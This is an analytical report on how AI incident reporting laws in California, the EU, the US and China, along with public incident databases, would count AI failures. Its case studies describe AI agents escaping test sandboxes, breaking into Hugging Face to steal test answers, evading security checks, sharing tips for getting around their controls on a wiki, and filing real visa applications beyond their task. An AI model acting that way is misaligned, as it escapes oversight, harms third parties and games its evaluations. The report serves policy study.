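Even then, some of the most serious events will be missing from AI Act reports. If a medical device that contains AI contributes to a patient's death, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, and must report only breaches of fundamental rights law under the AI Act. A similar exception applies to providers in other fields that already have equivalent reporting duties. A count of AI Act reports would understate deaths involving AI in European hospitals, so an analyst would have to add the device regulators' figures.

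The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. The Act only requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The details come from the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show that they comply. Kodama and Chen list its deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance in other ways. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duty since August 2026.

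A first report under the Code must contain far more than California requires, including the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause and any connected pattern found in monitoring, such as data on near misses, can follow later, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider must update an open case every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

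The EU's Code lets providers group several similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, so there may be fewer reports than incidents. It also requires providers to look beyond their own systems for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), that includes monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report. SB 53's reporting section contains no such requirement. Companies that follow the Code should therefore detect a larger share of incidents than they would under California's rules alone.

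It is less clear whether a breach counts when nobody suffers one of the four harms. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition doesn't mention them. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidance includes such breaches but isn't binding. A cautious company might therefore report every major breach while a less cautious one reported none, and both could defend their reading of the law.

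### The US federal process

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The current process began after Anthropic told the State Department on October 8, 2026 that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, responded that disclosure was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the instruction a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

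The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. On November 12, Michael was still describing progress towards national reporting standards, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

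*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, contains the most precise federal definitions so far. NIST sets technical standards, NSA gathers intelligence and CISA protects critical infrastructure. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition requires no harm and no effect outside the company, and it covers development and evaluation as well as use. If an outsider tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so it does not count the prompt as the primary cause of a control incident.

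The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The guidance therefore covers many more events than SB 53 or the EU AI Act, but companies can ignore it without breaking any law. Federal totals will mean little until the rules are final, because a careful company that follows the guidance could file dozens of reports while a careless one files none. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as future work.

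Companies also have legal reasons to say as little as possible. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and when the company knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The task force has discussed ways for banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026, according to Constantin.

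### China's rules on networks and online content

China's Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting took effect on November 1, 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. The Measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. Possible causes include human action, attacks, vulnerabilities, and defects or failures in software or hardware.

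The text does not single out AI, but this wording is broad enough to cover some AI incidents. If a faulty AI agent deleted a company's customer database, that could count as a software failure that harmed data. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself would not count, because the chatbot, the network and the data would all be working normally. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which have a computer system or information as their target. Under China's Measures, the duty to report depends on damage to the target. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, that company would have to report the breach, but the agent's developer might have no duty under the Measures.

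Operators must report incidents that reach the second-lowest of four grades, "relatively major". An incident qualifies if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government bodies two, and other operators four. They must submit a full account within 30 days of the end of the response. Operators face heavier penalties if reporting an incident late, reporting it falsely or concealing it leads to serious consequences. Those who took reasonable precautions and reported properly can expect leniency.

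China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services separately require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so a chatbot's answer about a banned subject could be reportable there but not in California or the EU. Any figures the Chinese authorities published on these reports would therefore partly measure censorship.

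When *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compared the rules of China, the US and the EU, China had no regime for frontier models like California's. The paper finds that frontier developers' safety policies correspond to prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's four-phase emergency response framework. It recommends that Chinese regulators require both such policies and evaluations for catastrophic risks.

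Comparing China's cybersecurity reports with AI Act reports would be a mistake because they cover different kinds of incidents. A better European counterpart is the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Even then, someone would first have to identify the incidents that involved AI.

South Korea and Japan offer even less to compare. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. It sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and does not require incident reporting.

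### Events that the laws leave out

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 60 people, the deaths would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Deaths caused by a loss of control could still be reportable, because that part of the definition has no such exclusion, but secrecy would probably keep most military incidents out of any public count. A comparison based on these laws therefore covers only civilian AI, and a country could look safe even if its armed forces had frequent accidents with AI.

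The rules on internal testing are harder to summarise. SB 53 covers incidents inside the company and requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. However, most failures in testing hurt nobody and fall below the harm threshold. In the EU, the Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It is therefore doubtful whether a company must report what an unreleased model does in a test. China's generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public.

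*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that the US state and EU rules have gaps in their coverage of near misses and of incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. The US federal guidance covers both but is voluntary. A developer may therefore have nothing it must report, whether it catches its models' failures in the laboratory or never tests for them.

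Thresholds based on computing power exclude smaller models, however widely people use them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below its threshold. The developer of an open model may never learn of such an attack anyway, because the copies run on other people's computers. A serious outbreak would be more likely to be reported under China's Measures, since the victims must report it whatever software caused it.

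### How to match two definitions

The regimes count different events, so an analyst comparing two of them needs a definition that fits both. The analyst first splits each legal definition into elements, such as who is covered, what caused the event and how bad the harm was. Each element of the first law is then marked as equal to, narrower than or broader than its counterpart in the second, or as having no counterpart. The common definition uses the narrower version of each element and excludes any kind of event that either law leaves out.

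Here is the result for SB 53 and the AI Act's duty for general-purpose models:

| Element | SB 53 | EU AI Act | SB 53 compared with the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁵ operations | Narrower |
| Death as a harm | Included | Included | Equal |
| Severity of injury | Any bodily injury, if it follows loss of control or access to weights | Serious harm to health | Broader |
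| Cause of death or injury | Loss of control, access to weights, or a listed catastrophic risk | Any direct or indirect contribution by the AI | Narrower |
| Damage to property | More than $1 billion, from a listed catastrophic risk | Serious harm | Narrower |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate category | Serious and irreversible disruption | Absent |
| Breach of fundamental rights law | No category | Included | Absent |
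| Harm to the environment | No category | Serious harm | Absent |
| Deception of the developer without harm | Included if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No category | Broader |
| Internal use before release | Included | Doubtful | Broader |

SB 53 covers few causes of injury, but for two of them it covers any bodily injury, where the EU requires serious harm. A broken finger caused by a model that had escaped its developer's control could therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU. Splitting the definitions this finely prevents the common error of marking SB 53 as narrower on injuries because it covers so few causes.

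The two laws clearly overlap on only a small set of events. The model must have used at least 10²⁶ operations in training and be on the EU market. The event must have caused death or serious injury through loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights, or catastrophic harm of the kind SB 53 lists.

Three invented events show how the matched definition works. In the first, a released frontier chatbot encourages a man to kill himself, and he does. The EU may require a report because the chatbot indirectly led to a death, but nobody lost control of the model in California's sense, so the analyst drops the event. In the second, a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring. California may require a report, but nobody was harmed, so the analyst drops this event too. In the third, a released model evades its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient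 dies. Both laws cover this event, so the analyst keeps it.

A match this strict will often leave no incidents to count. If Fischer and Presta are right that no breakout has clearly met California's definition, then none has clearly met the narrower common definition either. We cannot rank two jurisdictions that both have a count of zero, especially when neither authority publishes its individual reports.

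The analyst could loosen the match by keeping events that only one law covers and labelling them. This would show more of what went wrong, but the extra events could not be used to compare rates. The table is more useful for incidents already known from court records, company disclosures or the press, because those sources give the details needed to check each element. California's yearly summary will probably not give those details, since the state could satisfy the law with a single anonymised total.

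Adding China's cybersecurity rules would shrink the common set further, because the event would also have to damage a network, a computer system or data. The hospital case might still qualify if it happened in China and the disruption was large enough to be graded "relatively major". A death caused by a robot that had escaped its developer's control would not qualify if every computer system remained intact.

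## The same incidents judged under different reporting laws

An analyst can use invented cases to compare two legal definitions, and documented incidents to see how the laws treat real failures. These documented incidents, called reference events, are checked against several regimes to see which would record each one. Since the facts of an event are the same under every regime, a difference in the result cannot come from a difference in safety.

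The analyst first writes down the facts on which the laws depend, such as whether the AI system was on the market, what harm followed and when the developer found out. The analyst then marks each element of each law's definition as met, not met or unclear. It helps to use all the laws as they stand on one date, even if some of them came into force after the event. Whether anyone filed a report belongs in a separate column, because companies sometimes report events they don't have to and fail to report events they should. The method tests only the first factor in the formula for the capture share, which is the share of events that meet the threshold.

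### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models exploited security flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in to about July 10. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16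 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got its own security alert on July 19, made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on July 21.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 did not apply. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides it into three elements, all of which must be present.

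The first requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, had no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception grew stronger in August, when an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans.

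The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The statute's exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes. The article says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

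Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and this breach fell far short of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. Someone arguing for a report could quote OpenAI, which called the breach a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the developer is the first to judge whether the breach meets this requirement, and it can defend either answer.

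California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would presumably be the same there. Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, cited the breach when they introduced it, but even that bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

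### Whether EU law required a report

European Commission officials said that OpenAI had notified them of the breach before it became public, according to a news report on the site of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required this notification.

The case against a duty to report depends on which model did the damage. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Küsters adds that this gap is structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before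 release.

However, the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report. OpenAI says Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But it is less clear that Sol's part in the breach caused serious harm on its own.

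The exemption arguably did not protect the unreleased model. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, though it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

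Even if the Act applied to both models, the breach would meet its definition only if it had led to one of the four harms listed there. Serious harm to property seems the most plausible, given the compromised servers and stolen code. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but it cannot widen the Act's definition. An analyst should mark the EU result as disputed.

If Sol had carried out the whole attack alone, the main objection to a reporting duty in the EU would disappear, but the outcome in California would not change. If the attack had instead killed someone, it could have qualified in California as a death caused by loss of control, but the question of which model was responsible would remain in the EU.

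### One breach, three different counts

The breach therefore adds one report to the EU's count but does not add to California's count of critical safety incidents. It appears in at least three entries in the OECD's public monitor of news reports. The monitor listed *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on July 21 and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) a week later. On August 23 it added *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which also covers models from Meta and Anthropic. A comparison of these totals would show the fewest incidents in California, where OpenAI is based.

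If the servers had been in China, any duty to report would have fallen on Hugging Face, not on OpenAI. OpenAI says its agents obtained limited private data, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. The breach would therefore probably have been below China's thresholds for leaked personal data and direct losses.

A regulator can also learn about an event without receiving anything it would count as an incident report. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office after their models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By early September the Commission had sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies. The EU could therefore know far more about failures in testing than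 its count of incident reports suggests.

### The visa applications and the wiki

The visa applications that prompted the US federal reporting process did much less harm. According to Hoefer, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

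This event does not meet the first element of SB 53's test. It injured nobody, and nothing in Anthropic's disclosure, as Hoefer describes it, suggests that the model was deceiving its developer. None of the four harms listed in the EU rules occurred either. But the model took actions that nobody had instructed and that went beyond the limits of its task. Hoefer thinks the event looks much like a control incident under the US federal guidance, which does not require harm.

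The third event took place on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI agents used it as a message board for about two months in the spring of 2026. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tips for getting around their controls, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers made this public on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

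In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) checks the wiki episode against the EU's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights law, and messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. SB 53's fourth category fits somewhat better, since the agents were helping one another escape controls, but a catastrophic risk would be hard to show.

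OpenAI appears to have reported the episode to the EU anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7 that a report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He did not disclose when the company sent it. No one has said which legal provision it was filed under, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis suggests two reasons to report an event below the threshold: the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

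Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, contradicts this, saying that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Regnier's statement to reporters is stronger evidence, but his quoted words do not name the incident, so Euractiv may have taken them to refer to the earlier report. The AI Office does not routinely publish the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot check what OpenAI reported.

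The table shows the three events under each set of rules. The federal column uses the voluntary guidance of October 2026, which came after all three events.

| Event | Meets SB 53's threshold? | Meets the EU AI Act's threshold? | Reported to the EU's AI Office? | Control incident under US federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to state officials | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
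| Visa applications | No | Probably not | No known report | Probably |
| Wiki messages | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, according to Reuters; no, according to Euractiv | Probably |
| Count | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

As written, the Californian and EU laws produce almost the same count here. A generous reading of SB 53 would include the Hugging Face breach and make the two ranges identical. So the gap between California and the EU seems to come mostly from OpenAI's decision to report when its duty was unclear. The gap between these two laws and the federal guidance comes from the rules, because only the guidance covers a loss of control that harms nobody.

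A company can also treat similar events differently under one law. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it did not read the term narrowly every time, and the number of reports it files would be a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave.

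### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Three events are too few to reveal much about how reporting criteria fail in general. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten documented incidents through one set of criteria, based on the state of regulation in April 2026. They wrote the criteria themselves, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. The criteria decide whether an incident needs international coordination ("escalate"), only a warning or support ("alert"), or no international response ("discard"). They amount to eight questions:

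1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to escalation, even without harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
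5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If the incident was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Five of the ten incidents reached "escalate". One was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two were Russian influence operations, one of which planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. The other two were psychological harm among chatbot users and sexualised deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok.

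Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The other three incidents did not meet the criteria. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets fell under the military exclusion. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but its AI had not caused the danger and could only have helped to detect it. A reader who thinks that military deaths or missed warnings deserve an international response could reasonably argue that the criteria should have covered the last two.

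The deepfakes and the psychological harm came closest to not being escalated. Grok produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single image or conversation usually fell below the severity threshold, so these cases could meet the criteria only through the fourth question, which groups related incidents. But when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical definitions, neither group reached the required severity level in any one category of harm. Both scored just below it in several categories, and the scale has no method for combining them. The decision to escalate them seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

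Gomez and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the EU AI Act are likely to miss harm that builds up from many small incidents. SB 53 assesses a "single incident" and has no rule for combining many small ones. The EU AI Act recognizes that risks can spread at scale but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern. Harm that continues at a low level across a large population also has no start date from which a reporting deadline could run. Companies would have to report it permanently if its existence alone triggered a report; otherwise, it would never be counted.

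The study identifies two other causes of missed incidents. Both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred, but a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its data whether it has breached fundamental rights law. California's threshold for catastrophic harm is precise, but it would exclude a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.

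The Hugging Face breach happened after the study's April cut-off. It would probably have reached "escalate" at the third question, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and that question does not depend on harm. The study is better evidence of why criteria fail than of how often they fail. Its five escalations out of ten are not a detection rate of 50%, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk and judged them with their own criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

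### Events that nobody outside has heard of

An analyst can only test incidents that are already public, and those are unlikely to be typical. Outside researchers exposed the wiki messages and the RubyGems activity, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may also have had such failures without disclosing them.

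For the same reason, the three events cannot be used to estimate the share of incidents that any regime captures. California's count of zero does not mean that SB 53 misses everything, because the law mostly covers events that cause death or injury, and none of these did. All three also left traces on third-party websites, where outsiders might find them. If a model disabled its developer's monitoring without leaving the company's network, nobody outside the company would know of an event to test against the reporting laws.

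## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Most countries have no law requiring companies to report AI incidents, and the authorities that do receive reports publish little of what they learn. Analysts who want a figure for each country therefore tend to use public databases, which volunteers or software compile mostly from news stories. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, media and academic reports probably cover only a small share of incidents. The missing share also differs between countries, so comparing them requires an estimate of it.

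### The public databases

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

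Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The eight outlets that supplied the most articles were all based in the United States or Britain. In the March 2025 version of the database, which Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed in *From Incidents to Insights*, the number of articles per incident ranged from 1 to 58, so counting articles instead of incidents would mostly measure how well known the incidents are.

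The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its entries automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and add details such as the severity of the harm and the country where it happened. The monitor adds about 30 entries a day.

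It collects articles about an event for up to four days, so a later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate entry. Countries where victims often sue, like the United States, probably get more duplicates as a result.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publication. It defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so a harm that nobody publicises does not count as an incident. AIAAIC also lists controversies that many people would not call incidents, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator.

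| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | Public submissions, which editors review | Software selects and labels news stories | Public submissions, which editors review |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) | Sudden public events that cause disruption or loss, and controversies |
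| Size | About 1,600 incidents at the end of July 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 |
| Language | Sources mostly in English; editors translate some others | News from many countries, with English summaries | Entries in English |
| Countries | No country field as of May 2024 | A country tag on most entries, added by a language model | US 46.9%, UK 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3% (May 2024) |

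The choice of database can change a count by a factor of ten. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents that affected workers in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. The searches differed, however. The 600 were identified using the monitor's own labels and covered only the United States over 19 months, and 35% of them were future threats. Ledford selected the 57 by hand from all years and countries, and excluded harms that had not yet happened. But an analyst who took one country's figure from the monitor and another's from the AI Incident Database would be comparing numbers as different as these.

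### Why the counts follow the news

AIAAIC's breakdown had 59 entries for the United Kingdom and 21 for India. India has about 21 times as many people, so the UK had roughly 59 times as many entries per person. AI is unlikely to harm Britons 59 times as often, even if they use more of it. Language can't explain the whole gap either, because India has a large English-language press. AIAAIC's editors and submitters may simply read British newspapers more often than Indian ones.

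Press freedom affects how many incidents a database records, because most entries depend on a journalist being able to investigate and publish. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database added two alleged wrongful arrests, in Maryland and Florida, that followed facial recognition matches. Police in a country without a free press could make many such arrests without any of them appearing in the database. Atherton and McGregor list press freedom, language and access to legal records among the influences on what the database contains, and warn that a country with no records may still have had incidents.

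Some harms are unlikely to make the news even where the press is free. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. The damage to each person is small, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

A single editor's search can also cause a surge in recorded incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of fake videos around Kosovo's elections led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs there. But the cluster does suggest how many incidents a similar search might find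 in other small countries that no editor has looked at closely.

These additions also change the figures for past years. The Maryland arrest took place in 2021 but entered the database five years later. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps updating its counts for earlier years, so two analysts who download it at different times can get different totals for the same year. The count for the most recent year will usually be too low, which makes that year look safer than it was.

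The OECD's monitor covers more of the world's press, but counting the hazards it records can make a country look more dangerous because its government took precautions. In November 2026, for example, the monitor recorded a hazard in Norway after the government restricted new data centres for fear of electricity shortages.

Removing the hazards helps, but a tag showing where the harm occurred is still weak evidence of whose AI caused it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website, the monitor tagged the entry with Australia. An analyst comparing American and Chinese AI systems needs to know who developed and deployed each one.

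Media interest also shifts between types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some have taken a growing share of coverage while others have declined or have risen and fallen. If one country's harms are mostly deepfakes and another's are mostly privacy breaches, a shift in media interest could reverse their ranking.

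Dividing each country's incidents by its number of AI news stories would correct for some of this. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, does this for the whole monitor and finds that the number of incidents has risen but their share of AI-related events has stayed stable. In comparisons between countries, however, a country whose government allowed stories about new AI products but suppressed those about accidents would have a very low share and look safer than it is.

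### A country index that uses these counts

*Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) ranks 40 countries and comes from a group directed by Yi Zeng in Beijing. It is part of the same project as *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), a broader assessment of AI governance. It scores each country on 12 dimensions, one of which, "AI Safety Incidents", uses data from the OECD's monitor. A lower score for the group of indicators that includes incidents means "more exposed safety issues and more governance pressure".

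The incident score comes closer to meeting the need for a single definition than to meeting the other conditions for comparing incidents per use. The same software applied the OECD's definition to news from every country, which is more consistent than adding up reports made under different laws. However, the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, the month after the data ended, and has been relabelling older entries since. The same calculation might now produce different scores.

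The index does much worse at accounting for exposure, meaning how much AI each country uses. The summary of its method mentions no adjustment for this. It lists only "percentile-fit normalization" of the raw data, with details in an appendix of the AGILE Index. Rescaling by percentile changes the distances between countries but not their order, so it can't correct a ranking that is wrong because one country uses more AI.

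The summary also gives no estimate of capture shares, which could matter a lot. AIAAIC has 59 times as many entries per person for the UK as for India. Suppose the UK's capture share were 25 times India's, as wide a gap as the one between police records of road injuries in Hong Kong and Hyderabad. The two countries would then have the same true rate if Britons used AI about 2.4 times as much per person as Indians.

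The incident score therefore can't show which country's AI is safer, and a government could improve its score by stopping newspapers from reporting failures. The index also cites the rise in the monitor's count, from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024, as a sign that the global situation is becoming "increasingly severe". But incidents remained a stable share of AI news, which suggests that much of the rise came from greater coverage of AI.

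The damage to the overall ranking is limited because most of the other dimensions measure laws, institutions, research and international cooperation. The United States came first (76.0 points), ahead of the UK (74.6) and China (72.7), although it probably had the most entries in the monitor. The index is meant to measure how ready governments are to deal with AI risks and is suitable only for that purpose.

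### Starting from deaths

Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, which victims may not mention to anyone. A death usually produces a certificate and often an investigation. If two countries record nearly all deaths involving a type of AI system, an analyst can compare deaths per use directly and ignore the less reliable counts of minor harm.

Deaths can also serve as an anchor for estimating the total:

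estimated injuries = recorded deaths × injuries per death

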